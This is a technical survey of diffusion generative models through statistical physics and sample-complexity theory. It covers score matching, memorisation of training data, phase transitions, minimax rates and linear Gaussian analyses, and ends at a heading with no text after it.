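# Statistical physics of diffusion models: the Curie-Weiss ferromagnet, memorisation and the sample complexity of the score

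## How diffusion models work and why an exact fit copies the training data

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, borrowing from the physics of systems out of equilibrium, and it became widely used from about 2020. In *Diffusion and Flow Matching*, Bertrand and Massias (2026) call diffusion and the closely related method of flow matching the leading techniques for generating images, audio, video and proteins.

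During training, a program adds Gaussian noise to the training images, and the network estimates the noise in each corrupted image. The training loss is the average squared error of that estimate. Because the training set is finite, one can write down the function that minimises this loss, and a model that used it could only return images from the training set (memorisation). Trained networks, however, often produce new images that appear to come from the same distribution as the training data (generalisation). Much of the statistical physics of diffusion models is an attempt to explain this difference.

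Real networks do sometimes copy their training images. In 2023 Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*) generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion from the captions of its 350,000 most-duplicated training images, and found 107 near-copies. That year Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*) found that about 1.88% of random Stable Diffusion outputs strongly resembled a training image. Webster (*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*), also in 2023, extracted training images from Midjourney v4 as well.

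In a more recent count, copying fell steeply as the training set grew. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained small models on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs, and drew 500 samples from each. With 200 training images, 401 of the samples were copies. With 500 images, 103 were copies, and with 1,000 there were 2 copies in one run and 6 in another. The comparison found no copies from the model trained on all 50,000 images, but it covered only 2,000 of those images. A draw of 500 could also easily miss rare copies. Carlini and colleagues recovered 1,280 different CIFAR-10 images from about a million samples, a rate of at least one copy per 800 or so.

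These counts depend on what qualifies as a copy. A common rule, which Bertrand and Massias give, classes a sample as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The rule is easy to compute but can miss copies of duplicated images. If the training set holds the same picture twice, the two distances are equal, so the rule classes a perfect copy as new. Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in its training set.

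Diffusion models can also generate images that are not copies of their training data. In a 2024 experiment described in Bertrand and Massias's tutorial, Kadkhodaie and colleagues split a set of images into two halves with no picture in common, trained one model on each half, and started both from the same noise. With enough training images (about 10,000, according to the tutorial), the two models produced nearly identical new images, which they could not have done if each had only stored its own half.

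### The forward and the reverse process

Let a be one data point, a list of d numbers; for a CIFAR-10 image d = 3,072. The forward process adds noise to it according to the stochastic differential equation

dx = −x dt + √2 dW, starting from x(0) = a.

Here t is the diffusion time and W is Brownian motion, whose increment over a short interval dt is Gaussian with variance dt in every coordinate. The first term shrinks the data towards zero while the second spreads it out. Multiplying by e^t removes the shrinkage and leaves d(e^t x) = √2 e^t dW. Integrating from 0 to t gives a Gaussian with mean a and variance e^(2t) − 1, and dividing by e^t again gives

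x(t) = e^(−t) a + √Δ z, with Δ = 1 − e^(−2t),

where z is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. At t = 5 the factor in front of a is already below 0.007, and x is almost pure noise.

Write P(x, t) for the probability density of the noised data. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, s(x, t) = ∇ log P(x, t), and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Anderson proved in 1982 that a process of this kind can run backwards if one adds a correction built from the score; Achilli (2026), in *Statistical Physics of Generative Diffusion*, gives a short derivation. In one small step from t to t − dt, a sample moves as follows, with z′ a fresh draw of noise:

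x(t − dt) = x(t) + [x(t) + 2 s(x, t)] dt + √(2 dt) z′.

The x(t) inside the bracket undoes the shrinkage. The score is the only unknown in the equation, and its term moves the sample towards denser regions, which offsets the spreading. Generation starts at a large t from pure Gaussian noise. If the score is exact, the samples have density P(x, t) at every t, and at t = 0 they follow the data distribution.

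### Why predicting the noise estimates the score

Nobody can differentiate log P directly, since P is the unknown distribution of, say, all photographs. The way round this is to condition on the clean data point. For a fixed a, the noised point x is Gaussian with mean e^(−t) a and variance Δ, so

∇ log P(x | a) = −(x − e^(−t) a)/Δ = −z/√Δ.

The full density P(x, t) is the average of P(x | a) over all a. Taking the gradient of that average and dividing by P(x, t) weights each a by its probability given x, which gives

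s(x, t) = −E[z | x]/√Δ.

Now E[z | x], the average noise given the corrupted image, is also the prediction of z with the smallest mean squared error. A network that minimises the squared error in predicting the noise therefore yields the score once one divides its output by −√Δ. This is denoising score matching, an equivalence that Vincent established in 2011. Substituting z = (x − e^(−t) a)/√Δ gives a second form,

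s(x, t) = (e^(−t) E[a | x] − x)/Δ,

in which the score points from the sample towards the shrunken best guess of the clean image.

### The empirical score

The derivation averages over the true data distribution, while training has only n examples a₁, …, aₙ. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, write the loss that networks minimise in practice as

L = (1/n) Σᵢ E‖√Δ s(xᵢ(t), t) + z‖²,

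where xᵢ(t) is the noised version of aᵢ and E averages over the noise. Every step above still holds with the training set in place of the distribution. The exact minimiser is therefore the score of the noised training set, whose density is a sum of n Gaussian bumps, one around each point e^(−t) aᵢ. This is the empirical score:

s_emp(x, t) = Σᵢ wᵢ (e^(−t) aᵢ − x)/Δ,

wᵢ = exp(−‖x − e^(−t) aᵢ‖²/2Δ) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − e^(−t) aⱼ‖²/2Δ).

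The weights wᵢ are positive and sum to one; in machine learning this form is called a softmax. The best guess of the clean image is now a weighted average of the training images, with more weight on those closer to the sample.

Two training points on a line, at +1 and −1, are enough to show what happens. The weight of the point at +1 is then 1/(1 + exp(−2x e^(−t)/Δ)). Suppose the two points came from a standard Gaussian distribution. Its noised density is the same Gaussian at every t, so its true score, the population score, is simply −x. For a sample at x = 0.5 the numbers are:

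| Diffusion time t | Weight of +1 | Weight of −1 | Empirical score | Population score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (high noise) | 0.53 | 0.47 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.28 | −0.36 | −0.50 |
| 0.05 (low noise) | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | +4.74 | −0.50 |

At high noise, the two training points have almost equal weight, and the empirical score nearly equals the true score. They match this closely because +1 and −1 happen to have the same mean and variance as the Gaussian they represent. At low noise, the nearer point has practically all the weight, and the empirical score has the wrong sign and is nearly ten times as large as the true score.

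The sample cannot escape from there. When t is small, Δ is close to 2t and a single weight is close to one, so the bracket in the reverse step is approximately (aᵢ − x)/t. This pull towards aᵢ grows without limit as t goes to zero. Without the fresh noise, the gap between x and aᵢ would shrink in proportion to t. The noise keeps a spread of about √(2t) in each coordinate, which also vanishes as t goes to zero. The same conclusion follows from the density, whose n bumps have width √Δ and contract to n isolated points at t = 0. With more training points, one weight takes over later, but for any finite n the process still ends on a training point. Bertrand and Massias derive the same result for flow matching, where a deterministic equation carries noise to data.

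The best predictor of the random noise z is one that has stored the training set, because anyone who knows which image lies under the noise can subtract it and recover z exactly. In high dimensions a noised training image is almost always far closer to its own original than to any other, so the original is easy to identify. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) proves for a broad class of data that the remaining error is exponentially small in d. The copying therefore comes from the target itself, and fitting that target more accurately brings the model closer to copying. This differs from the usual account of overfitting in statistics, in which a flexible model fits random errors in its labels.

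A model can have a low training loss without copying its training data. The loss measures error at noised training points, and a network can do well there but depart from the empirical score at other points that a sample passes through during generation. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues therefore distinguish overfitting, where the training loss falls well below the loss on fresh data, from memorisation.

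### Terms from statistical physics

The weights wᵢ have the same form as the Boltzmann weights of statistical physics. A system at temperature T whose configurations have energies Eᵢ occupies configuration i with probability e^(−Eᵢ/T)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−Eⱼ/T) over all configurations. Setting Eᵢ = ‖x − e^(−t) aᵢ‖²/2 and T = Δ gives exactly the weights in the empirical score. Energy is then half the squared distance from the sample to a shrunken training point, and temperature is the variance of the noise. As a system cools, its probability goes from being spread over many configurations to being concentrated on those of lowest energy. Generation corresponds to cooling because the noise variance falls as it proceeds.

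Which configurations dominate depends on their number as well as their energy. A group of M configurations with the same energy E has total weight M e^(−E/T), which equals e^(−(E − T log M)/T). The quantity E − T log M is the free energy of the group, and log M is its entropy. The group with the lowest free energy carries the most weight. Copying starts at the diffusion time when one nearby training point has a lower free energy than the vast group of distant ones. For the whole system, the free energy is F = −T log Z, and the empirical score is −∇F/Δ.

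A phase transition is an abrupt change in the typical state of a large system as temperature or another control passes a critical value, as when water freezes. In the example with two points the change is gradual, with the weight of +1 climbing smoothly from 0.53 to 0.99995. Changes are sharper in large systems because energies are sums over d coordinates, so differences in free energy usually grow in proportion to d. Suppose that one group of configurations has a free energy lower than another's by g·d·T, so that the first group has a share 1/(1 + e^(−gd)) of the probability, and that cooling moves g from −0.01 to +0.01. The first group's share then goes from 0.475 to 0.525 if d = 10, but from less than one part in ten trillion to almost 1 if d = 3,072. As d tends to infinity, which physicists call the thermodynamic limit, the change becomes a jump at g = 0. Achilli describes this limit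 as the setting in which statistical physics can draw sharp boundaries between regimes. For an actual image, where d is finite, the theory predicts a steep but continuous change near the calculated time.

Symmetry breaking occurs when a system's laws treat several outcomes alike but each realisation ends in only one of them. A ferromagnet cooled below its critical temperature magnetises in one direction, although the opposite direction was equally likely. The reverse process for the two training points at +1 and −1 breaks symmetry in a similar way. The density of the noised training set is always the same at x and −x, but it has a single peak at zero above t ≈ 0.35 and two peaks below that time. Each run of the reverse process ends at one of the two points, and the noise determines which. Achilli credits Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) with the first description of generation as symmetry breaking.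 In the same year, Biroli and Mézard calculated how this symmetry breaking unfolds in the Curie-Weiss model, a simplified ferromagnet in which every atomic magnet interacts equally with every other.

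## Worst-case sample sizes for estimating the score, from 2020 onwards

A calculation in the Curie-Weiss model starts from a known data distribution. Statisticians have mostly assumed only that the distribution belongs to some broad class, such as all those with a smooth density, and asked how many training examples are enough to estimate the score of even the hardest distribution in the class. For high-dimensional data this number is enormous, and much of the work since 2020 has looked for assumptions that reduce it.

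The problem has two parts: how far a small error in the score moves the distribution of generated samples, and how many examples it takes to make that error small. In *Score Approximation for Diffusion Models on Arbitrary Low-Dimensional Structures*, Mu, Shang and colleagues (2026) also consider how large a network must be to represent the score, a question that has received less attention.

### From score error to sampling error

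Let ŝ be a learned score, and run the reverse process with ŝ in place of s. The exact and the learned process have noise of the same strength and differ only in the term that steers them, by 2(ŝ − s). For such a pair, Girsanov's theorem gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the learned process from the exact one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

KL = ∫ E‖ŝ(x, t) − s(x, t)‖² dt.

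The integral covers the diffusion times of the run, and x follows the density P(x, t). The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most √(KL/2). If the score has mean squared error ε² at every t in a run of length T, the error therefore changes the probability of any event by at most ε√(T/2).

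The average is taken over P(x, t), the distribution that the noised training examples also follow, so the sampler needs accuracy only where there are data to estimate the score. A stricter criterion, without this weighting by density, would be impossible to meet. *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing* (Wibisono, Wu and Yang, 2024) gives the example of two Gaussians on a line, centred at 0 and 2^(−n). Nobody can tell them apart from n samples, but their scores differ by the same small constant everywhere, so the unweighted squared difference integrates to infinity.

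*Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (2022), which appeared at a conference in 2023, turned this into a theorem about the sampler that people actually run, with finite steps and a start from pure noise. In the version that Wibisono and colleagues use, the data have a finite second moment m², and the score at every t is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance between two points. The step size η is at most of order 1/L. The total variation distance between generated and true distribution is then at most of order

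e^(−T) √K + (L√(dη) + Lmη + ε) √T,

where K is the KL divergence between the data and pure noise. The first term is the cost of starting at a finite T, the terms in η come from the finite steps, and ε is the score error. Huang, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling*, split the last part further, into the error due to finite data and the error due to incomplete optimisation.

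Later papers weakened the assumptions and cut the number of steps. *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization* (2023) reduced the dependence on d to almost linear. *High-accuracy sampling for diffusion models and log-concave distributions* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest version so far. The early theorems needed about 1/δ² steps to reduce the sampler's own error to δ, and the standard sampler always needs at least about 1/δ. The 2026 sampler needs a number of steps proportional to the intrinsic dimension of the data and to the cube of a logarithm of 1/δ. The result assumes only a finite second moment and a score that is accurate in mean square.

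They achieve this with a different sampler, based on rejection sampling, which proposes a point from a simple distribution and accepts it with a probability that depends on the target density. A diffusion model supplies only the gradient of the log-density, but integrating that gradient along a path gives the difference in log-density between the endpoints. The gradient at a random point on the path therefore gives an unbiased estimate of that difference. The algorithm combines a random number of these estimates to accept or reject the proposed point with the right probability. The guarantee uses a weaker distance than total variation. This distance compares only the averages of functions that are bounded by 1 and have slope at most 1.

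### How many examples a smooth density requires

Block, Mroueh and Rakhlin (2020), in *Generative Modeling with Denoising Auto-Encoders and Langevin Sampling*, gave what they believed were the first bounds on the error of a denoiser trained on n examples in d dimensions. If the denoiser can be any bounded Lipschitz function, the squared score error at a fixed noise level falls as n^(−2/d), up to logarithms. Halving the error then requires 2^(d/2) times as many examples, or 32 times as many at d = 10 and about 10^150 times as many at d = 1,000. For networks with limited weights, the rate can improve to 1/n if such a network fits the data well. Their bound on the error of the generated samples also grew exponentially with d. They analysed Langevin dynamics, in which the sampler spends a long time at each noise level and its samples need not follow the distribution over which the score error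 is small.

The minimax rate is how fast the worst-case error over a class of densities falls with the sample size n under the best possible estimator. It depends on how smooth the densities are. Roughly, a density has smoothness β if it has β bounded derivatives. With β = 1, the density changes at most in proportion to distance, and with β = 2, so does its gradient.

A simple estimator shows where the rate comes from. Put a Gaussian bump of width b on each training point and average the bumps. (Apart from the shrinkage factor, this is the density of the noised training set from the previous section.) The blur shifts the estimate by about b^β if β is at most 2, which contributes b^(2β) to the squared error. This is the bias. The variance depends on how many training points lie within reach of a typical location, which is about n·b^d, and is therefore about 1/(n·b^d). A wide bump has a large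 bias and a narrow one a large variance. The two are equal at b = n^(−1/(d+2β)), where the squared error is about

n^(−2β/(d+2β)).

No density estimator has a better exponent in the worst case. Ignoring all constants, a squared error of 0.01 with β = 2 requires n = 10^((d+4)/2) examples. That is 10^7 at d = 10 and 10^502 at d = 1,000, a dimension still smaller than that of a CIFAR-10 image.

*Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki, 2023) proved that diffusion models come close to the best possible rate. The theorem covers densities in Besov spaces, which measure smoothness in an averaged sense, with error measured in total variation or in Wasserstein-1, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It requires that training properly minimises the loss over a suitable class of networks, which must be limited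 because the unrestricted minimiser is the empirical score. *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reports that later work reached a total variation error of ε with about ε^(−(d+2β)/β) examples, without requiring a bounded density or a smooth score. At ε = 0.1 and β = 2, this again gives 10^7 examples for d = 10 and 10^502 for d = 1000.

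The score of the clean data is harder to estimate than the density because the score involves a derivative. Wibisono and colleagues determined the minimax rate for Lipschitz scores, which correspond to β = 2, and subgaussian data, whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The squared error is of order n^(−2/(d+4)), up to logarithms. At d = 10, a squared error of 0.01 therefore requires about 10^14 examples, compared with 10^7 for the density.

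The proof by Wibisono and colleagues relies on empirical Bayes, a branch of statistics that recovers clean values from noisy measurements and learns the distribution of the clean values from the same data. It applies here because denoising and estimating the score are equivalent. They blur the training set with Gaussian noise of variance h and take the score of the result. Where the estimated density is below n^(−2), they divide its gradient by n^(−2) rather than by the density, to keep the estimate from exploding. A theorem from empirical Bayes bounds the error by the distance between the blurred training set and the blurred true density, which gives a variance of about 1/(n·h^(d/2+1)). The bias is about h. Setting the two equal gives h = n^(−2/(d+4)), and the squared error has the same size.

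A sampler can still reach the faster density rate because it can stop at a small diffusion time η and never use the score at t = 0. Wibisono and colleagues bound the squared score error at any later t by about 1/(n·η^(d/2)·t). Integrating this bound over the run, as in the KL formula, gives 1/(n·η^(d/2)) up to a logarithm. With η = b², this is the variance of the density estimate.

These figures are calculated from the exponents alone. The lower bound of Wibisono and colleagues holds for a fixed d, and its constant has an unspecified dependence on d. They list proving that the n required to estimate the score must grow exponentially with d as an open problem. They credit McDonald with such a proof for the density in 2017.

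### Low-dimensional, clustered and discrete data

Models train successfully on far fewer than 10^502 images, so the distribution of photographs cannot be a worst case among smooth densities. One explanation is that photographs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than a photograph has pixels. Several papers from 2026 prove that the intrinsic dimension, written d* here, can then replace d in the exponent. These papers define d* in slightly different ways and make very different assumptions.

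Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data*, assume that the data lie on a single smooth, compact surface. According to Mu and colleagues' summary, the density on the surface must have smoothness β and stay above a positive constant, and the surface must have positive reach. The reach is the largest distance from the surface within which every point has a unique nearest point on it. A sphere's reach is its radius, and a sharply curved surface has a small reach. Under these conditions, the Wasserstein error is of order n^(−(β+1)/(d*+2β)), and the size of the network grows only as a power of the number of pixels, with an exponent that increases with d* and the curvature. In one earlier theorem of this type, the hidden constants grew exponentially with the number of pixels.

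Wu and Cai drop the requirement that the density stay above a positive constant, which rules out empty space between clusters. Their data lie on several linear subspaces of dimension at most d*, with zero probability where the subspaces cross and a non-negligible share of the data on each. Within each subspace the data need only be subgaussian. The score of one noised cluster is then the sum of a pull straight towards the subspace, which has an exact formula, and a score within the subspace, which has at most d* dimensions. About ε^(−max(d*,2)) examples give a Wasserstein error of ε. The proof uses a kernel estimator, which Wu and Cai describe as a theoretical device and not a practical substitute for a network.

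Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026), in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, assume the least about the shape of the data. They require a finite moment of sufficiently high order, and they define the dimension d* by how many small balls are needed to cover nearly all of the probability. With suitable networks, the Wasserstein error from n samples is about n^(−1/d*).

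| Result | Main assumption on the data | Wasserstein-1 error | Examples for error 0.1 at d* = 10, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One smooth surface, smooth density above a positive constant | n^(−(β+1)/(d*+2β)) | 5 × 10^4 (β = 2) |
| Wu and Cai | Several linear subspaces, subgaussian on each | n^(−1/max(d*,2)) | 10^10 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Finite moment | n^(−1/d*) | 10^10 |

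Smoothness is thus worth a factor of about 200,000 in this example, even at the same intrinsic dimension.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on images. They took an image generator with 128 input coordinates, set all but 10 or all but 100 of them to zero, and trained diffusion models on 1,000 to 10,000 of the resulting pictures. The models for 10 coordinates did clearly better on a standard measure of image quality at every training-set size, and the gap widened slightly as n grew. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of the exponent. Pictures that vary in only 10 ways are also less diverse, and models with larger training sets took more training steps because each model made 50 passes through its data.

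Smoothness assumptions fit real images badly, if only because pixel values stop abruptly at 0 and 255. Mu and colleagues show that a network can represent the score without these assumptions. For any data in a bounded region, the network size required for a given accuracy depends mainly on d*, because the added Gaussian noise smooths even a fractal distribution. Their result leaves open how many examples it takes to train the network.

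For discrete data, the relevant structure is the number of variables that interact at once. Suppose each data point has d variables, each with S possible values. Such data have no gradient, so the ratio of the probabilities of two states that differ in one variable replaces the score. Without further assumptions, the best possible error is of order S^d/n. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Categorical Markov Random Fields via Discrete Diffusions*, Kumar and Deb (2026) assume that the probability is a product of factors with at most m variables each, and that changing one variable changes the probability by a bounded factor. The KL divergence of the generated distribution is then of order S^m/n, up to logarithms and a power of d, and no method has a better dependence on S and n.

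The Curie-Weiss model, in which the atomic magnets interact in pairs, has S = 2 and m = 2. For d = 32 magnets and an error of n = 0.01, S^d/n gives about 4 × 10^11 examples and S^m/n gives 400. The second figure omits a power of d, which would raise it considerably because 32 magnets form 496 pairs.

Noise destroys the product structure, which makes the proof difficult. Kumar and Deb address this by writing the noised distribution as a weighted sum over the sets of variables that have kept their clean values. The weights depend only on the noise level and the remaining factors only on the data, so one network can use the same parameters at every noise level. In their experiments with 32 variables, networks that shared parameters this way had a lower score error than fully connected ones.

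### When data suffice but computing time does not

All of these theorems bound the number of examples, not the time needed to process them. Song (2024), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation*, showed that time can be the obstacle. The proof uses "Gaussian pancakes", data that look like a standard Gaussian in every direction except one hidden direction, along which they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. Trying candidate directions one after another finds the hidden one with a number of examples polynomial in d (at most some fixed power of it), but the number of candidates grows exponentially with d. The score itself is simple enough for an ordinary residual network to represent.

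Song proves that any fast method for estimating this score could also be used to detect the layers quickly. The pancakes are far from a standard Gaussian in total variation. By the sampling theorem, the two scores must therefore differ noticeably in mean square, since otherwise a sampler using the Gaussian's score would produce pancakes. So comparing an estimated score with the Gaussian's known score at random points shows which distribution the data came from. A root-mean-square error of order 1/√(log d) is small enough for this.

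Detecting the layers is hard under the cryptographic assumption that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of recovering a secret vector from many linear equations in modular arithmetic, each with a small random error. Detection is also hard if certain worst-case problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (2025) uses a different route, through density estimation, to derive the hardness of score estimation for Gaussian mixtures from LWE.

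These assumptions are unproved, though Song called them widely believed in April 2024, and lattice problems are central to the new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Papers from 2024 and 2025 cannot show that the assumptions still hold in late 2026. A fast algorithm for LWE would remove this argument for hardness, but some evidence would remain. Other proofs show, without any cryptographic assumption, that a large family of methods that use the data only through averages cannot learn such distributions efficiently.

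The theorem applies to classes of distributions that contain the Gaussian pancakes, and the score may well be easier to estimate for photographs. It also shows that an accurate score can be more than a user needs, because a generator that ignored the layers and returned plain Gaussian noise would pass every fast test run by someone who did not know the hidden direction.

### A small score error and copying

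Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, object that none of these error bounds accounts for copying of the training data. Their counterexample is the empirical score. They prove that its mean squared error, averaged over diffusion times from some δ > 0 up to T, becomes arbitrarily small once n is exponentially large in d. By the sampling theorem, the generated distribution is then close to the true one. They also prove that a sampler that uses this score and stops at δ returns training points with a little Gaussian noise added. They conclude that a good generative model must meet some criterion besides closeness to the true distribution.

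Both theorems are correct, but together they establish less than the title suggests. The total variation bound holds for a given training set, so generated samples are hardly more likely to lie within a given distance of a training point than fresh data with the same amount of noise. When n is large enough for the first theorem, the training points are so dense that a blurred copy of one looks like a new example. Li and colleagues illustrate the copying with CIFAR-10, where the generated images are plainly blurred training images. But the dataset's 50,000 images are far fewer than the number at which their theorem guarantees an accurate score.

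The objection applies more strongly to how these theorems measure error. They average it over t ≥ δ, which leaves out smaller t. If the sampler continues to t = 0, it returns exact copies, even though the measured score error is unchanged.

Wasserstein distance is also poor at detecting copying. A model that only returns its training examples has a Wasserstein-1 error of about n^(−1/d*) on data of intrinsic dimension d* > 2. The theorems of Chakraborty and colleagues and of Wu and Cai give the same rate, so reaching it does not show that a model generalises rather than copies. The rate of Zhang and colleagues is faster for every d* > 2. No distribution concentrated on n points can match it, so a model that reaches it must produce something other than its training set.

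## Gaussian data: how many examples a linear score needs (2023 to 2026)

The worst case among smooth densities in 1,000 dimensions requires about 10^502 examples. If the data are Gaussian, tens of thousands to tens of millions are enough, depending on how one measures the error. There is far less to learn because the mean and the covariance matrix C determine a Gaussian completely. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the average product of the deviations of variables i and j from their means. Biroli and Mézard (2023), in *Generative diffusion in very large dimensions*, solved this case before they turned to the Curie-Weiss model. They let the number of examples n and the dimension d grow together and ask how fast n must grow, whereas statistical theory usually holds d fixed.

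### The score of Gaussian data

Suppose that the data have mean zero. The noised point x(t) = e^(−t) a + √Δ z is then a sum of two independent Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian, with covariance e^(−2t) C + Δ I, where I is the identity matrix. The logarithm of its density is quadratic in x, and the gradient of a quadratic function is linear:

s(x, t) = −W x, with W = (e^(−2t) C + Δ I)^(−1).

The eigenvectors of C are d perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction. Along each eigenvector, the score is −x/(e^(−2t) λ + Δ). The denominator is close to λ near t = 0 and close to 1 at large t, whatever the value of λ, so errors in the covariance distort the score most at low noise.

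A linear score can only generate a Gaussian. Generation starts from Gaussian noise, and each reverse step multiplies the sample by a matrix and adds fresh Gaussian noise, which gives another Gaussian. If the data are not Gaussian, the best linear score reproduces only their mean and covariance. For example, the two training points at +1 and −1 have mean 0 and variance 1, so their best linear score is −x. A model with this score does not copy the two points, but it also generates samples between them.

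### Thresholds at d and d² examples

In practice C is unknown, so training must rely on the sample covariance Ĉ = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ. If training uses unlimited noise draws for each example, the model generates a Gaussian with covariance exactly Ĉ. Biroli and Mézard use one noise draw per example at each t, which adds errors but doesn't change the thresholds.

Each entry of Ĉ is an average over n examples and has an error of about 1/√n. When the matrix of these errors multiplies a vector of length one, each of the d coordinates of the result has size 1/√n, so the result has length √(d/n). Hence

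Ĉ = C + √(d/n) R,

where R is a random matrix with eigenvalues of order one. If n is much larger than d, the random term is small compared with the eigenvalues of C. The spread of the eigenvalues then comes out right, as does any quantity that depends only on that spread.

The eigenvectors are harder to learn because d eigenvalues in a range of order one lie only about 1/d apart. In perturbation theory, the amount by which the random term mixes two eigenvectors is proportional to its matrix element between them, about 1/√n, divided by the gap between their eigenvalues. For eigenvectors with neighbouring eigenvalues, this ratio is about d/√n, which is small only if n is much larger than d². Between the two thresholds, each learned eigenvector is a blend of true ones whose eigenvalues lie within about d/n of each other, or roughly 30 directions at d = 1,000 and n = 30,000.

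Biroli and Mézard say the argument is not fully rigorous, because it assumes that R has no preferred directions. The d² threshold also applies only to closely spaced eigenvalues. An eigenvector whose eigenvalue is far from the others mixes with each of the other eigenvectors by only about 1/√n, or √(d/n) in total, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough to find it.

### How far the generated data are from the true data

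When the data have identity covariance, every true eigenvalue is 1. With d = 1,000 dimensions and n = 4,000 training examples, the sample eigenvalues lie between (1 − √(d/n))² = 0.25 and (1 + √(d/n))² = 2.25, according to the Marchenko-Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices. The variance of the generated data is therefore nine times as large along some directions as along others, and which directions these are depends on chance in the training set. Near t = 0, the learned score along the lowest-variance direction is −4x, although the true score is −x.

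Whether this error is small depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Its square divided by d is the mean squared displacement per coordinate. When the true covariance is the identity, this equals the average of (√λ̂ − 1)² over the sample eigenvalues λ̂, which is about d/(4n) when n is much larger than d. Total variation distance depends on the sum of (λ̂ − 1)² over all d directions, which is about d²/n, so it is small only when n is much larger than d².

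| Examples n, for d = 1,000 | Range of sample eigenvalues | Squared Wasserstein distance per coordinate | Sum of (λ̂ − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 0.065 | 250 |
| 100,000 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.0025 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.00025 | 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.994 to 1.006 | 0.0000025 | 0.01 |

The normalised Wasserstein distance thus goes to zero when n is much larger than d, and the total variation distance goes to zero when n is much larger than d². With 100,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, a typical coordinate is off by only 0.05 standard deviations. But an observer who knew both covariances could combine the small errors in all directions and usually tell generated data from real data.

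Merger and Goldt (2025) find in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* that for n > d the KL divergence of the generated distribution from the true one is about d/(4n) per coordinate. The total over all d coordinates is d²/(4n), which is small only if n is much larger than d². The result holds for any Gaussian data, because rescaling every direction to variance 1 leaves the KL divergence unchanged. By Pinsker's inequality, about 12.5 d² examples (12.5 million for d = 1,000) are enough to reduce the total variation distance to 0.1.

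### Linear denoisers with few examples

When the number of examples n is smaller than the dimension d, the training set has no variation in at least d − n directions. *A solvable generative model with a linear, one-step denoiser* (Halder, 2024) calculates the effect for data with the same variance in every direction and a model that removes all the noise in a single step. At very low noise, the generated data have the right variance in the directions that the examples span and none in the others. The full KL divergence is infinite when some directions have no variance, so Halder approximates it by its second-order term in the variance errors, which gives (d − n)/4. Once n exceeds d, only terms due to the noise remain, and they fall steadily as n grows.

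Merger and Goldt regularise by adding a small constant c to every sample eigenvalue, which keeps the divergence finite. A missing direction of true variance λ then adds about ½ log(λ/c) to the divergence, so directions with less variance add less. This helps with photographs, whose eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power of their rank, because most of the directions missing from a small set of photographs have little variance.

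Pairing each example with only one noise draw greatly increases the denoising error when n is close to d. In *Precise Performance of Linear Denoisers in the Proportional Regime*, Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026) prove that if the noise has the same strength in training and in use, the error is n/(n − d) times the best possible for a linear denoiser. This factor is 4/3 at n = 4d and 11 at n = 1.1d. But matching the noise strength is not always optimal. In their simulations, a denoiser trained with better-chosen noise often outperformed one that puts Ĉ into the exact formula.

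Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, show that a shortage of data acts like extra noise. They add noise of variance σ² without shrinking the data. Averaged over training sets, the learned linear denoiser equals the ideal one for a larger noise variance κ, which solves

κ = σ² + (κ/n) Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

In the case with 4,000 examples, noise of variance 0.1 acts like noise of variance 0.128, so the denoiser removes too much of the variation along weak directions and pulls samples towards the mean. The sum roughly counts the directions whose variance exceeds κ, so the correction can be small even when n < d if few directions are strong.

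Networks trained on face photographs showed part of this pattern. With 1,000 images or fewer, they mostly copied training images, which a linear model cannot do. At 3,000 images the copying had stopped, but the samples varied too little along directions of low and medium variance. This shortfall vanished at about 30,000 images. The theory was less successful at predicting which starting noise would lead two separately trained networks to different images. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the measured differences, which were also much larger than predicted.

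### What a denoiser learns first

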